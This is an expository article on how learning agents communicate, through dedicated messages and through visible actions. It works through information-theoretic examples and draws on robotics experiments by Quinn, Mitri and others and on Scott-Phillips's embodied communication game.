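# Implicit and explicit communication among learning agents: telling what behaviour conveys from what messages convey

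## Learning agents, messages and visible actions

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. Each agent usually sees only part of that environment, so it can benefit from what the others know. Another agent may send it a message, which is a symbol or a list of numbers sent over a dedicated channel, with no effect other than being received. The agent can also get information by watching what others do. If a robot turns back halfway down a corridor, an observer can infer without receiving a message that the corridor is probably blocked.

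Communication is explicit when agents send messages over a dedicated channel, and implicit when information travels through their actions in the environment (moves, bids, pushes, anything that changes the world or the rewards) or through the visible effects of those actions. *Communication Methods in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Wittner, 2026) makes the same distinction, though other authors define the terms differently. Most work on learned communication is about messages. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 181 publications on languages that artificial agents develop for themselves. It excluded implicit communication, including what agents convey by where they position themselves, which is a reasonable limit for a survey. Agents that can communicate both ways may learn to use either or both, so a person who reads only the messages can badly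 misjudge what the agents communicated.

### Policies, rewards and partial views

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing what to do next, given what it has observed so far. The reward is a number that scores how the task is going, and training adjusts the policy so that the total reward over an episode (one run of the task) tends to rise. Under partial observation, no agent sees the whole state of the world. Private information is anything one agent knows and another does not.

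The standard model for agents that share a reward is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (2024) defines it with a set of agents, a set of world states, a set of actions and a set of observations for each agent, and three functions, T, O and R. At each step all agents act at once, T determines how their actions change the state, O determines what each agent then observes, and R gives one reward for the whole team. Agent i's policy is π_i(a_i | h_i), the probability that it takes action a_i after the history h_i of what it has seen. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that if each agent has its own reward, the model becomes a partially observable stochastic game (also called a Markov game), of which the Dec-POMDP is a special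 case.

Agents are normally trained together by a learning algorithm that can draw on information from all of them, but afterwards each acts on only its own history. Wittner describes this as the most common arrangement in the field. During training, the agents can settle on a convention, a regularity that they then follow without exchanging anything in the episode. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, give an example with two robots that must meet on a grid as soon as possible. If robot 1 sees robot 2 at location A, they meet at one place; otherwise they meet at another. The sighting can replace a message only because both policies already contain the rule.

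### Adding a channel for messages

Goldman and Zilberstein add a message channel to such a model by defining an alphabet of messages and a penalty for sending each one. The alphabet includes a null message, which has no penalty, for an agent with nothing to send. Each agent's policy then has one part that picks environment actions and another that picks messages, and both can depend on the messages received. *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication* (Lowe, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) similarly divides an agent's possible actions into environment actions, which directly affect the world and the rewards, and communication actions, which are sequences of symbols that the other agents observe one step later. Sending messages carries no penalty in the paper's games, a condition game theorists call cheap talk.

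Goldman and Zilberstein study agents that share a language from the start. They prove that no language beats simply exchanging observations when those observations jointly determine the state of the world and every message costs the same. In research on emergent communication, agents start without a shared language. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, describe the symbols in these experiments as having no semantics and no rules of use when a simulation begins. The designer supplies the channel and the reward, and the symbols can acquire meaning only through the agents' play.

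At first a sender, the agent whose message or behaviour is under study, emits symbols at random, and the receiver responds at random. Now and then the receiver happens to do the right thing and both collect a reward. A common learning rule, REINFORCE, then makes the choices that led up to the reward a little more likely. This slightly strengthens a chance pairing between a symbol and a situation, which makes the symbol slightly more useful to the receiver, and the process repeats until the pairing is firm. The result is an emergent protocol, which maps situations to messages and messages to responses without anyone having written it down in advance. Which symbol ends up with which situation is arbitrary, so two runs of the same experiment can finish with opposite codes. *The Five Ws of Multi-Agent Communication* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents from separate training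 runs have often failed to understand each other. Agents built on large language models differ because their messages inherit meaning from the human text in their pretraining.

Agents can exchange lists of real numbers instead of discrete symbols. The training algorithm can then pass error corrections back through the channel from receiver to sender, and Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the agents effectively form a single large network. With discrete symbols and training by reward alone, each agent has to treat the others as part of its environment.

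Agents can communicate successfully with messages that don't mean what an observer would guess. In one experiment that Lazaridou and Baroni describe, a sender saw two photographs, one of them marked as the target, and sent a single symbol to a receiver that had to pick out the target. The photographs showed about 500 kinds of object. Bouchacourt and Baroni later trained agents on the same game and found that they did nearly as well when tested on blobs of random noise as on the photographs. The agents were probably using the symbols to compare shallow visual properties of the two images, which was all the task required, rather than to name objects such as "dog" or "car".

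### Games where agents only talk, and games where they also act

The photograph game is a referential game. It belongs to the family of Lewis signalling games, which *Deep Learning Agents and the Emergence of Compositional Languages* (Bailey, Child and Weyde, 2026) describes as by far the most common task in the field. Behaviour can't inform anyone in this game, because the round ends when the receiver points at a picture.

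Wagner, Reggia and colleagues (2003), in *Progress in the Simulation of Emergent Communication and Language*, call such games nonsituated because the agents' only actions are sending and receiving signals. A situated agent also deals with food, predators or other agents in ways that are not communication, and its outputs can change the environment or its own internal state. Perceiving objects is not enough to make an agent situated on their definition. In a nonsituated game, the receiver can identify the target picture only from the message, so Lowe and colleagues accept task success there as an adequate measure of communication. In a situated game, agents may score higher only because they choose better moves.

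Behaviour can inform only in situated games, and only if the behaviour or its effects reach another agent's observations. In the basic version of Goldman and Zilberstein's meeting task, the robots cannot see each other, so neither can convey anything to the other by how it moves. If the robots carry flashlights, what one observes depends on what the other does. A robot can also learn about the other without seeing it. If some squares have room for only one robot, a robot on such a square knows that the other is somewhere else. Oliehoek, in a chapter on planning in Dec-POMDPs, gives an even simpler case, in which one agent has the action "mark blackboard" and another has the observation "marked blackboard". This is already a means of communication, although the formal model does not distinguish it from any other action and observation.

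Researchers study such cases much less than those in which agents can only talk. Of the 34 main studies that Bailey and colleagues tabulate, three use an interactive environment. That proportion probably understates the work on situated agents, because the survey concentrates on whether emergent languages have composable parts, which favours simple games. Peters and colleagues list several dozen studies set in grid worlds. Still, the workshop paper *Situated Communication* also describes most research on emergence as unsituated, with tasks that last a single step. Much of what researchers know about emergent protocols therefore comes from settings where agents could convey information only through messages.

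### A scout, a partner and some bits

A very small situated game can show what changes when messages compete with visible actions. A goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right, and a scout knows which. The scout takes one visible step, left or right, and sends one message, 0 or 1. A partner sees both and then picks a side, and the team earns a reward if the partner picks the goal's side. The step does not otherwise affect the reward. A partner that ignores the scout will be right half the time.

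How much does the partner learn from the message, and how much from the step? The usual measure is mutual information, which is how far knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the goal G and the message M it is

I(G; M) = Σ p(g, m) log₂ [ p(g, m) / ( p(g) p(m) ) ],

where the sum runs over every combination of goal and message, and p(g, m) is how often that combination occurs. The unit is the bit. One bit is exactly the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, or in where the goal lies. If goal and message are unrelated, p(g, m) equals p(g) p(m), every logarithm is zero, and so is the total.

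The same formula applies to the step S. Suppose the scout steps towards the goal three times in four, whichever side the goal is on. The two matching combinations (goal left with step left, goal right with step right) each have probability 3/8, and the two mismatches each have probability 1/8. Each side and each step has probability 1/2, so the product in the denominator is always 1/4. The sum is 2 × 3/8 × log₂ 1.5 + 2 × 1/8 × log₂ 0.5, or about 0.44 − 0.25 = 0.19 bits, which is perhaps less than one would expect from a hint that is right 75% of the time.

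If the same scout also sends a message that is always correct, the message by itself carries 1 bit, but the partner has already learned part of that bit from the step. The message adds the conditional mutual information, I(G; M | S), which is the mutual information between the goal and the message when the step is known. Calculating it means applying the mutual information formula separately for each value of the step, using the probabilities given that step, and averaging the results. After a step to the left, the goal is on the left with probability 3/4, and the message is then 0; with probability 1/4 the goal is on the right, and the message is 1. The sum is 3/4 × log₂ (4/3) + 1/4 × log₂ 4, about 0.81 bits, and a step to the right gives the same result. So the message adds 0.81 bits to the 0.19 from the step, which makes 1 bit in all. In general, the information in the step and message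 together equals the information in the step plus the information in the message given the step.

### Four codes for the same job

A reliable scout can convey the whole bit in different ways. REINFORCE does not favour any of them in advance, because a reward strengthens everything the scout did in the episode, including both its step and its message. Four of these codes are useful to name.

| Code | The scout's step | The scout's message | Bits about the goal in the message alone | Bits in the step alone | Bits in the message once the step is known |
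|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message code | always left | 0 if the goal is left, 1 if right | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Movement code | towards the goal | always 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Duplicate code | towards the goal | 0 if the goal is left, 1 if right | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Combined code | left or right at random | 0 if the step was towards the goal, 1 if away from it | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The message code varies only the message, and the movement code varies only the step. Whichever one varies carries the full bit, because something that never varies cannot carry information. In the duplicate code, either one is enough to identify the goal. The message alone is worth 1 bit, but it adds nothing for a partner that has seen the step and already knows where the goal is.

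The combined code is the odd one. Write left as 0 and right as 1, for the step and for the goal. The message is then the exclusive-or of the two, which is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. There are four equally likely cases:

- goal left, step left, message 0
- goal left, step right, message 1
- goal right, step left, message 1
- goal right, step right, message 0

Message 0 occurs in two cases, one with the goal on the left and one with the goal on the right, so the message alone gives the partner no information about the goal. The same is true of message 1, and of the step, which the scout chose at random. But once the partner knows that the step was to the left, message 0 can only mean that the goal is on the left and message 1 that it is on the right, which is a full bit of information. In effect, message 0 means "follow the scout" and message 1 means "go the other way". In classifying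 their simulated languages, Wagner and colleagues count an utterance as structured when the right response depends on the values of two channels together. This signal fits that category, with the scout's body as one of the two channels.

The combined code also works when the randomness comes from the environment instead of the scout. If an obstacle blocks one side at random and the scout steps to the clear side, the step by itself is unrelated to the goal. Combined with a message meaning "same side" or "other side", it shows which side the goal is on.

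A partner that has learned the code picks correctly every time under all four codes, so the team's score does not distinguish them. A log of the messages is not much more useful, because it would show 0 bits about the goal under both the movement code, where the channel is idle, and the combined code, where the partner could only guess without the channel. The last column distinguishes those two codes, but it is zero both for a constant message and for a perfectly accurate one that repeats the step. All three columns describe only the scout, so they do not show which signal the partner uses. The partner's choices do not show this either under the duplicate code, where a partner that reads only the messages will behave exactly like one that watches only the step.

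## Where implicit communication ends and explicit communication begins

The scout's game has a clear boundary because its designer made every act either an environment action, like the step, or a message, and never both. Researchers who study animals, robots or control systems often have less clear cases, and they draw the boundary differently. Some go by the channel, some by whether the sender meant to inform anyone, and some by how the behaviour came about. The same behaviour can be implicit by one standard and explicit by another, so two papers on "implicit communication" may be about different things.

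### Channel, intent and function

One way to distinguish explicit from implicit communication is to check whether the agents have a dedicated channel. Quinn (2001), in *Evolving Communication without Dedicated Communication Channels*, points out that such a channel includes both behaviours whose only function is signalling and sensors that detect only those signals. Anyone with the agents' specifications can check for both without knowing the agents' goals or how they learned.

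Some behaviour is still hard to classify. A hint in the card game Hanabi passes information in a form the rules prescribe, but it also uses up a token the team may need later. Strictly speaking, using up the token makes the hint an environment action, although few players would call it implicit.

Bernard, Wischmann and colleagues (2023) describe a harder case in *The evolution of behavioral cues and signaling in displaced communication*. They evolved pairs of simulated agents on a circular track with a nest and five foraging sites, one of which held food. Only the sender could detect the food, but the pair scored according to how long the receiver spent there. While both were in the nest, the sender could transmit a signal of any strength, so the obvious solution was to use a different strength for each site.

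The agents ended up scoring more than twice as well as agents that could not transmit. Receivers relied on when the signal began and how long it lasted, not on its strength. Fixing the strength left the average score at 0.471, against 0.472 without the restriction. Shifting the start of the signal significantly lowered performance in 38 of the 40 populations, and constraining its duration did so in 21. Both the start and the duration depended on the sender's movements, since a sender coming from a site near the nest got back sooner.

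This communication was implicit, even though the information passed over a dedicated channel and the receiver could not have picked it up without one. The sensible way to apply the channel criterion is to ask which of the sender's choices carried the information. Here the sender's arrival varied with the food's location, and the channel only made the arrival detectable. The message was the strength of the signal, which carried almost no information. Someone who knew only that there was a channel and that scores had doubled would probably have concluded that the communication was explicit.

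Bernard and colleagues also found that the agents could have done better by using the channel. When senders had to move at a fixed speed in a fixed direction, so that arrival times could not vary, the populations evolved to use signal strength and reached a higher score (0.510). But populations that could move freely needed, on average, 42 times fewer generations than these constrained populations to beat the best score possible without communication. Their arrival times already depended on where the food was, so receivers could exploit them almost from the start.

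*Effects of Nonverbal Communication on Efficiency and Robustness in Human-Robot Teamwork* (Breazeal, Kidd and colleagues, 2005) distinguishes explicit from implicit communication by the sender's intent. Communication is explicit if the sender intends to share particular information, and implicit if the information comes from behaviour that the sender did not produce in order to share it. In the experiment, people new to the robot used speech and gestures to guide it through a physical task. Questionnaires and video recordings supported the hypothesis that implicit nonverbal communication helps a human-robot team perform.

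This is a natural criterion for people, who can usually say afterwards what they meant. Applying it to a trained network means ascribing purposes to the network. The reward strengthened the scout's step and its message together, and nothing in the policy shows that one was meant and the other incidental. A behavioural test, such as whether an agent acts differently when no other agent is there to see, would be too broad a substitute. A robot that merely avoids collisions would pass it, because it swerves only when something is in its way.

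Intent and channel can also give different classifications when people communicate. Cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi's theory of "behavioural implicit communication" covers practical actions that someone performs partly so that others will notice and understand them. For example, a host might start washing up at midnight both to clean the dishes and to tell the guests it is time to leave. This is explicit by intent, because the host means to inform the guests, but implicit by channel and in Castelfranchi's terminology.

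In *Implicit and explicit communication in decentralized control*, Grover and Sahai (2010) informally define communication as implicit if either the message or the channel is implicit. The message is implicit if the control system itself generates the content to be communicated, and the channel is implicit if the system under control serves as the medium. Witsenhausen's problem, a puzzle about two controllers, has both an implicit message and an implicit channel.

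An implicit message can also occur without an implicit channel, and vice versa. If a robot pushes a crate and then radios the crate's new position to a partner, the message is implicit because the robot's own action determined what there was to report, but the radio is a dedicated channel. If the robot instead receives a weather forecast and pushes the crate left for rain or right for sun, the message comes from outside and the crate is an implicit channel. A definition based only on the channel would count just the second case as implicit communication, whereas Grover and Sahai's definition covers both. Their distinction is useful because an agent that can change what it will later have to report can sometimes make the report easier to send.

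Biologists tend to define signals by their function. Their standard definition comes from John Maynard Smith and David Harper. *The Transition from Animal to Linguistic Communication* gives a version slightly modified by the cognitive scientist Thom Scott-Phillips, in which a signal is an act or structure that affects the behaviour of other organisms, that evolved because of those effects, and that works because the response has evolved too. A push also makes another animal move, but it is not a signal because it works without an evolved response.

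The definition requires both the act and the response to be adapted to the interaction. If only the response is adapted, *The evolution of communication* calls the behaviour a cue. *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests* (Mitri, Floreano and Keller, 2009) gives the example of a small rodent that can't cross the forest floor without making some noise, which helps a predatory bird find it. The rodent did not evolve to rustle for the bird's benefit. If only the act is adapted, as with the push, the behaviour is coercion.

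When agents learn, training can take the place of evolution in the definition of a signal. The distinction between cue and signal then does not match the distinction between channels, since a movement can be a signal and a light that nobody designed to inform can be a cue. The definition is hard to apply because it depends on history. Of two robots with the same wiring and identical behaviour, one could be signalling and the other only giving cues, because their behaviour came about in different ways. Someone given a finished network may have no record of how it was trained. Even with a complete record, a shared reward makes it hard to establish that training strengthened an action because of the response it produced.

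### Robots with wheels and no message channel

Quinn set out to explain how communication could start. A signal and the response to it are each useless without the other, so it isn't obvious how either could come first. Biologists usually answer that one of them already existed for another reason. For example, male water mites of one species court females by moving their legs rapidly, which makes vibrations in the water. On one account, this display exploits a response that females already had to vibrations from prey. Nothing similar can happen in a simulation where agents communicate only over a dedicated channel, because sending and receiving have no other use there.

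Quinn therefore simulated robots with no such channel. Each was a small cylinder with two driven wheels and eight infrared sensors, which could detect another robot up to about 5 cm away. Two robots started within range of each other in an otherwise empty space, and had ten seconds to move 25 cm without colliding or losing contact. They could easily cover the distance at their top speed of 8 cm per second, but staying together was harder. A robot that got more than about 5 cm ahead disappeared from its partner's sensors, and because a cylinder looks the same from every side, neither robot could tell which way the other was facing. The task seemed to need a leader and a follower, but Quinn had not assigned these roles.

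A small neural network controlled each robot, and an evolutionary algorithm bred populations of 180 networks for 2,000 generations. It scored each network over 90 trials with different partners, giving both robots in a trial the same score. Of 30 runs, 27 succeeded, with scores that stayed above 0.975 out of 1. All the successful populations ended up homogeneous, so neither robot in a pair had a built-in tendency to lead, and the two settled their roles by interacting.

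In the run that Quinn analysed closely, the interaction looks like a dance. Both robots begin by turning anticlockwise. Say that robot B is the first to come round far enough to almost face its partner, A. B moves up close to A, which is still turning, and shuffles backwards and forwards, staying between roughly 0.25 and 2 cm away. When A has turned far enough to face B, it backs off and B follows. The first robot to face the other therefore becomes the follower, and the second leads the way in reverse. (From a minority of starting positions the robots line up at nearly the same moment, and then they settle their roles in a more complicated way.)

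A might have reversed for some reason other than B's shuffling, so Quinn traced the path from the shuffling to the reversal through the network. Removing the neurons and links that did nothing left only two of the eight sensors in use, one on the left side and one at the front. When neither detects anything, a neuron that fires constantly keeps the robot turning anticlockwise, so its left sensor normally detects the partner first. What happens next depends on how close the partner is.

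- If the partner is very close, the left sensor saturates. Three consecutive time steps of this make a second neuron fire, which sets off another, and together with the constantly firing neuron they drive the robot backwards. It becomes the leader.
- If the partner is further away, the robot keeps turning until the front sensor detects it, and this sends the robot forwards. It approaches until it is so close that the left sensor makes it reverse briefly, after which it moves forwards again. This is the shuffle, and the robot becomes the follower.

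The same network thus contains both halves of the exchange. A reverses because B is close, and B comes close only because it faced A without first having found A right beside it. This is much better evidence than a correlation between the two movements, although it comes from one of the 27 successful runs.

The dance grew out of behaviour that had nothing to do with communication. From about generation 20 to 50, the robots just drove straight ahead. Over the next 50 generations they evolved to avoid collisions by stopping, turning or reversing a wheel. As a result, two robots heading towards each other would get stuck face to face, edging forwards and backing off. By generation 110, some robots had begun to back away when another robot stayed close for long enough. The other robot then had nothing in front of it, so it drove forwards again and followed the first.

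At first only one type of robot could do this, and only with a partner of the other type. Until about generation 370 the population consisted of leaders and followers, which became steadily better at their roles. Robots also began to circle, and later to turn on the spot, when they sensed nothing. This made close encounters more likely, which helped because an encounter could now end with the pair moving off together. The full dance, in which either robot can take either role, took roughly another thousand generations to evolve.

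The robots' communication is clearly implicit if classified by channel, since they had only wheels and proximity sensors. It is not obvious how to classify it by intent. Quinn has a good argument that the approach and shuffle are a signal by function, because the reversing response came first and the robots then evolved ways to trigger it.

Quinn, Smith and colleagues (2002), in *Evolving Formation Movement for a Homogeneous Multi-Robot System*, extended the task to three real robots, each with four infrared sensors and no radio link. The evolved team took on distinct roles and moved in formation. Each sensor emitted a beam and measured its reflection, but it also detected the other robots' beams, at almost twice the range, and its readings did not distinguish the two. A robot therefore revealed its presence just by sensing its surroundings, so an emission that other agents can detect need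 not be a dedicated channel.

### Communication or just coordination?

About a decade after Quinn's experiment, Arranz, Noble and Silverman repeated it in *The origins of communication revisited* to find out whether the result depended on Quinn's set-up. They kept the task but deliberately changed most other things, including the simulated sensors, and replaced the neural network with a short list of if-then rules. Many strategies evolved over 30 runs, and the most common and most successful one was much like Quinn's dance. The robots turned, lined up, stepped back and forth, and moved off with one of them in reverse. Evolution succeeded only if it tested each robot from the full range of starting distances and angles. When the starting positions were random, the runs failed completely.

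That is a convincing replication of the behaviour. But Arranz and colleagues doubted that the robots were communicating, on the basis of an argument that draws on the philosopher Ruth Millikan:

1. An organism's design can fit a regularity in its surroundings without representing it. A biological clock with a cycle of about 24 hours fits the length of the day, but it contains nothing that stands for the day. Millikan calls this a tacit supposition.
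2. Other agents are part of an agent's surroundings. A robot whose movements fit its partner's habits may be doing no more than presupposing those habits.
3. Communication requires what Millikan calls an intentional icon. One party has the function of producing it, following a rule that maps differences in the icon to differences in the world, and another party has the function of being guided by it. The honeybee's waggle dance qualifies, because its angle and duration correspond to the direction and distance of food, and the watching bees evolved to use it.
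4. If a movement has acquired these functions, there should be a history of selection on both sides, for producing the movement and for responding to it. Biologists look for exaggeration that makes the movement easier to recognise, which they call ritualisation.
5. The replicated dance arose and then stayed essentially the same, with no obvious mapping rule.

They concluded that the dance is a borderline case of signalling at best.

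The last step is the least secure, at least as applied to Quinn's own robots. In the analysed run, a robot shuffles close to its partner if it lined up first. Who lined up first is a fact about the world, although a very local one, and the partner's role depends on it. This looks like a mapping rule. The robots' history also includes selection for triggering the response, which is part of what the fourth premise requires. A sceptic could fairly reply that turning on the spot simply brings robots together, whatever it conveys. The fourth premise is also rather strict, since nothing favours exaggerating a movement that no partner ever misreads.

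Arranz and colleagues tried to give the robots a reason to communicate. They added noise of up to 16% to the sensors and gave some robots one or two bits of memory, which might give them something to communicate about. They ran each of the 18 combinations, including the original, 30 times. Noise lowered performance and memory raised it. In some runs with memory, the robots went from one step forwards and one step back to two steps each way, often shortly before the population began to achieve perfect scores. But this was not a general trend, and these runs did not have the highest average fitness. They suspected that the task was too easy to require communication, because each robot's partner is the only other thing in its world and the goal never changes.

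A more direct test would be to disable the response and let evolution continue. A turning robot would no longer be able to react to its partner's closeness, and the simulation would assign the roles instead. If the approach and shuffle then decayed over the generations, their effect on the partner must have maintained them. If they survived unchanged, they were probably just collision avoidance. Neither experiment included such a test.

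Arranz and colleagues illustrate the distinction with a driver picking up a passenger. In one version, the driver keeps circling the block, and the passenger comes out on seeing the car go by. They call this coordination without communication. In the other version, the driver honks three times and the passenger comes out in response, which they count as communication. The second version adds both a signal and a dedicated channel, the horn. A driver who slowed to a crawl outside the house would be signalling without a dedicated channel. In the first version, the passenger still learns from seeing the car that the driver has arrived, so the passing car is a cue, though not a signal. If implicit communication includes any information conveyed through visible behaviour, it includes cues.

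### From cue to signal

Mitri and colleagues tracked how selection changed a cue after it first appeared. They simulated groups of ten robots in an arena three metres square. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for every unit of time near the food and lost one for every unit near the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light without penalty, and the others could see it. The researchers bred from the best 20% of a thousand robots for 500 generations, and repeated the experiment 20 times.

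In the first experiment, the robots had no control over their blue lights, which were on half the time at random. A single robot's flashing therefore did not indicate whether it had found food. But as the robots evolved to find the food and stay there, they gathered around it, which concentrated their light there. After generation 2, blue light was always more intense near the food than elsewhere, and after generation 9 the robots were significantly attracted to it. This information came from the robots' positions, which the lights made visible from a distance. The blue light was a cue because neither the flashing nor the gathering had evolved to inform other robots.

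The second experiment let the robots' use of their lights evolve. The robots were now competing, because only eight of the ten could fit around the food at once, and lighting up there attracted rivals. Mitri and colleagues measured how well blue light indicated the direction of the food on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The measure peaked at 0.12 in generation 16, then fell sharply as robots stopped lighting up near the food. Responses to the light were now shaping how robots emitted it, so the cue had become a signal. It evolved to convey less information, but Mitri and colleagues use "signal" for any behaviour that selection has shaped to regulate the flow of information, including by suppressing it.

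Robots never completely stopped emitting light near food. As the light grew less informative, robots responded to it less, so emitting it near food did less harm. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near the food, while 11.2% did so more than half the time they were there.

A further test shows that the lights alone could badly mislead an observer. The researchers cut the mutation rate to a hundredth from generation 250 of some runs. Robots then lit up near the food a third less often, but the information in the light did not fall measurably. The robots had also become better at finding the food, so more of them were near it, which made up for their lighting up less often.

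Floreano, Mitri and colleagues (2007), in *Evolutionary Conditions for the Emergence of Communication in Robots*, had already studied robots of this kind in settings besides competition, and Mitri (2009), in *The Evolution of Communication in Robot Societies*, reports the experiments in full. The experiments compared groups of clones with groups of unrelated robots, and selection of the best groups with selection of the best individuals. When clones evolved under group selection, the robots in 12 of 20 runs came to light up mainly near the food and to approach blue light. In the other eight runs they lit up mainly near the poison, and in seven of those eight they avoided blue light, so the meaning of the light differed between populations. Being able to emit light improved a group's foraging in three of the four conditions but made it worse in the fourth, where unrelated robots competed as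 individuals.

Biologists would expect the order of events in these experiments. An act and a response that depend on each other are unlikely to appear together, so *The evolution of communication* predicts that cues or coercion will come first. Blythe and Scott-Phillips (2014), in *Simulating the Real Origins of Communication*, tested this with simulated foragers that could move around and switch on a light. Communication could emerge when the agents already switched on their lights on finding food, or when they already moved towards lights. When they started out doing neither, it did not emerge in any of 500 runs, even though it would have helped them find food. Adult humans, however, appear to be an exception.

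### Showing that a movement is a signal

People can start communicating without agreed signals because they can make it obvious that they are trying to communicate. In The Psychologist, Scott-Phillips gives the example of tilting a coffee cup to ask for more. The drinker has to convey both that they want coffee and that the tilt is a request, not just a movement. On a dedicated channel, the second part is rarely a problem because anything that arrives is almost certainly a message.

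*Signalling signalhood and the emergence of communication* (Scott-Phillips, Kirby and Ritchie, 2009) introduces the embodied communication game to isolate the second problem. Two people at separate computers each control a stick figure in a box of four squares. Each square is randomly coloured red, blue, green or yellow, with at least one colour appearing in both boxes. The players see both figures move but see only their own colours. They score a point if they finish on the same colour, and a pair's result is its longest unbroken run of points. The figures move only between the centres of squares, so the players can't trace letters, and the players have no other way to interact during a round.

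Of 12 pairs, seven managed to communicate, with best runs of 14 to 83 points. The other five never had a run of more than seven points, despite being fluent speakers of a language. Five of the seven successful pairs succeeded in much the same way. They first fell into the habit of going straight to one colour, usually red, whenever they had it. Eventually a player with no red square did something odd, such as going back and forth along one side of the box or making a full loop. The partner realised that this meant something like "no red", and chose another colour. After enough rounds the movement came to stand for one particular colour, usually the one they had both been choosing instead, and the pair could then easily add signals for the remaining colours.

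An odd movement stood out because players had a habit of going straight to red. To test how much this habit mattered, Scott-Phillips and colleagues ran a second version in which the colour that had just earned a point was never available to both players in the next round. Any code from the first version would still have worked perfectly, but a default colour could no longer earn two points in a row. Only two of 12 pairs succeeded in this version.

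The researchers also counted attempts to signal across both versions. In 17 of the 24 pairs, a player made the kind of repetitive movement that successful players had used to attract attention. The partner recognised the signal in all six of these pairs that already had a default colour, and in three of the 11 that did not. These groups are small, but the difference is large. An action that the task already explains is hard to recognise as a signal, so a sender with no channel may have to do something that would otherwise be pointless.

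### Conventions are not communication

The default colour conveys nothing. Each player goes to red because that has become the convention, and would do so even if the other half of the screen were blacked out. Such a convention raises the score above chance, so a good score is weak evidence of communication.

If each square gets its colour independently, a box of four squares contains at least one red with probability 1 − (3/4)⁴, or about 0.68. Both boxes contain red with probability about 0.47, or 0.48 given the rule that the boxes must share a colour. This convention therefore guarantees a point in slightly under half of all rounds. Players can score some more by luck, but a run of 50 or 80 points requires them to find out about each other's squares.

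Conventions can come from knowledge that agents shared before the game began, rather than from repeated play. Scott-Phillips and colleagues describe two people who win a prize if they independently choose the same one of three objects: a basketball, a football or a squash ball. If each knows that the other is their squash partner, they can both pick the squash ball without speaking.

In principle, we can distinguish convention from communication by preventing one agent from observing the other while leaving everything else unchanged. If the agents do just as well, they were relying on a convention. If they do worse, the observation was helping, though perhaps only by showing an agent where not to drive. Communication in the narrower sense also requires that the behaviour depend on private information that the receiver then uses. Suppose a driver and passenger have agreed to meet at eight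 o'clock. If the passenger walks out at eight without looking, they are relying on a convention. If the passenger waits at the window until the car appears, seeing it gives the passenger information that the agreement did not contain.

Most communication needs a convention, which is one reason people confuse communication with convention. Back-and-forth movement means "blue" only because a pair of agents has come to use it that way. The convention supplies the code, and information passes when one agent does something in the episode that the other could not have predicted from the code alone.

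### Why the working definition goes by channel

The three main criteria give quite different pictures of these cases.

| Case | Is there a dedicated channel? | Did the sender mean to inform? | Did the response shape the behaviour? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinn's robots | No | No agreed way to tell | Yes, according to Quinn; not shown, according to Arranz and colleagues |
| Lausanne robots, random light | Yes, but the information came from where the robots were | No | No, so it was a cue |
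| Lausanne robots, evolved light | Yes, and where the robots were still mattered | No agreed way to tell | Yes, towards hiding the food |
| Bernard and colleagues' foragers | Yes, but signal strength went unused | No agreed way to tell | Not at first; arrival times began as a cue |
| Embodied communication game | No | Yes, by the players' own account | Yes, the players chose movements for their effect |

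Only the first column can be filled in from the agents' specifications and a record of what they did. The second works for little besides people. The third is the most interesting scientifically, but it requires a history, and Quinn and his replicators disagreed even with a full one. The channel is therefore the most practical basis for a definition for learned agents. It also matches what an experimenter can manipulate, since an experimenter can usually change a message without changing a movement, or the reverse.

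This definition makes implicit communication very broad. It includes the host's deliberate washing-up, the rodent's rustling, and a pursuer whose position shows its teammates where the prey must be. Many biologists would not call the rustling communication. We still need the words "cue" and "signal" to say whether anything shaped the behaviour to inform, and they apply to messages as well as movements. The definition also leaves out whether an agent influenced the facts it reports, which is Grover and Sahai's point about implicit messages.

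An action that uses up a token or blocks a corridor is an environment action, no matter how conventional its meaning is. When a movement determines when or where the sender transmits a message, the information in that timing or place is implicit, and only what the sender varies in the message itself is explicit. A single flash of blue light can therefore carry explicit information in whether the robot chose to light up and implicit information in where it was standing.

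## How an observer learns from another agent's choice of action

When a robot turns back halfway down a corridor, an observer may conclude that the corridor is blocked. The observer has seen only the turn, so it must also be relying on what it already knows about how that robot behaves. Likewise, whenever an environment action conveys private information, the observer needs the actor's policy, or a good guess at it, to infer what the actor probably knew.

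### Working backwards from an action

The inference is an application of Bayes' rule:

1. Start with a probability for each possible hidden state, given everything known so far.
2. Multiply each one by the probability that the actor would take the observed action in that state.
3. Divide each product by the total, so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

If B(s) is the observer's belief in state s, and π(a | s) is the probability that the actor takes action a in that state, then

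P(s | a) = π(a | s) B(s) / Σ π(a | s′) B(s′),

where the sum runs over every possible state s′.

Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the corridor has a 10% chance of being blocked. While delivering parcels, the robot turns back 95% of the time when the corridor is blocked and 5% of the time when it is clear, perhaps because its battery is low. The observer sees the robot turn back. Multiplying each starting probability by the corresponding chance of turning back gives 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095 for "blocked" and 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 for "clear". Dividing 0.095 by the total, 0.14, gives about 0.68, so the observer should now be 68% confident that the corridor is blocked. If the robot had carried on instead, the same calculation would have lowered the figure to 0.6%, so an agent that does nothing unusual is informative too. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the card game Hanabi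 as a benchmark for AI, notes that when agents share a convention, the absence of a signal indicates that the situation calling for it has not arisen.

The 95% and 5% figures describe the robot, not the corridor. A patrol robot might turn round at the halfway point every time, while a robot that clears rubble might stay if it finds some and leave if it doesn't.

| The robot's job | Chance of turning back if blocked | Chance of turning back if clear | Belief that the corridor is blocked, after the robot turns back |
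|---|---|---|---|
| Delivering parcels | 95% | 5% | 68% |
| Patrolling | 100% | 100% | 10% |
| Clearing rubble | 5% | 95% | 0.6% |

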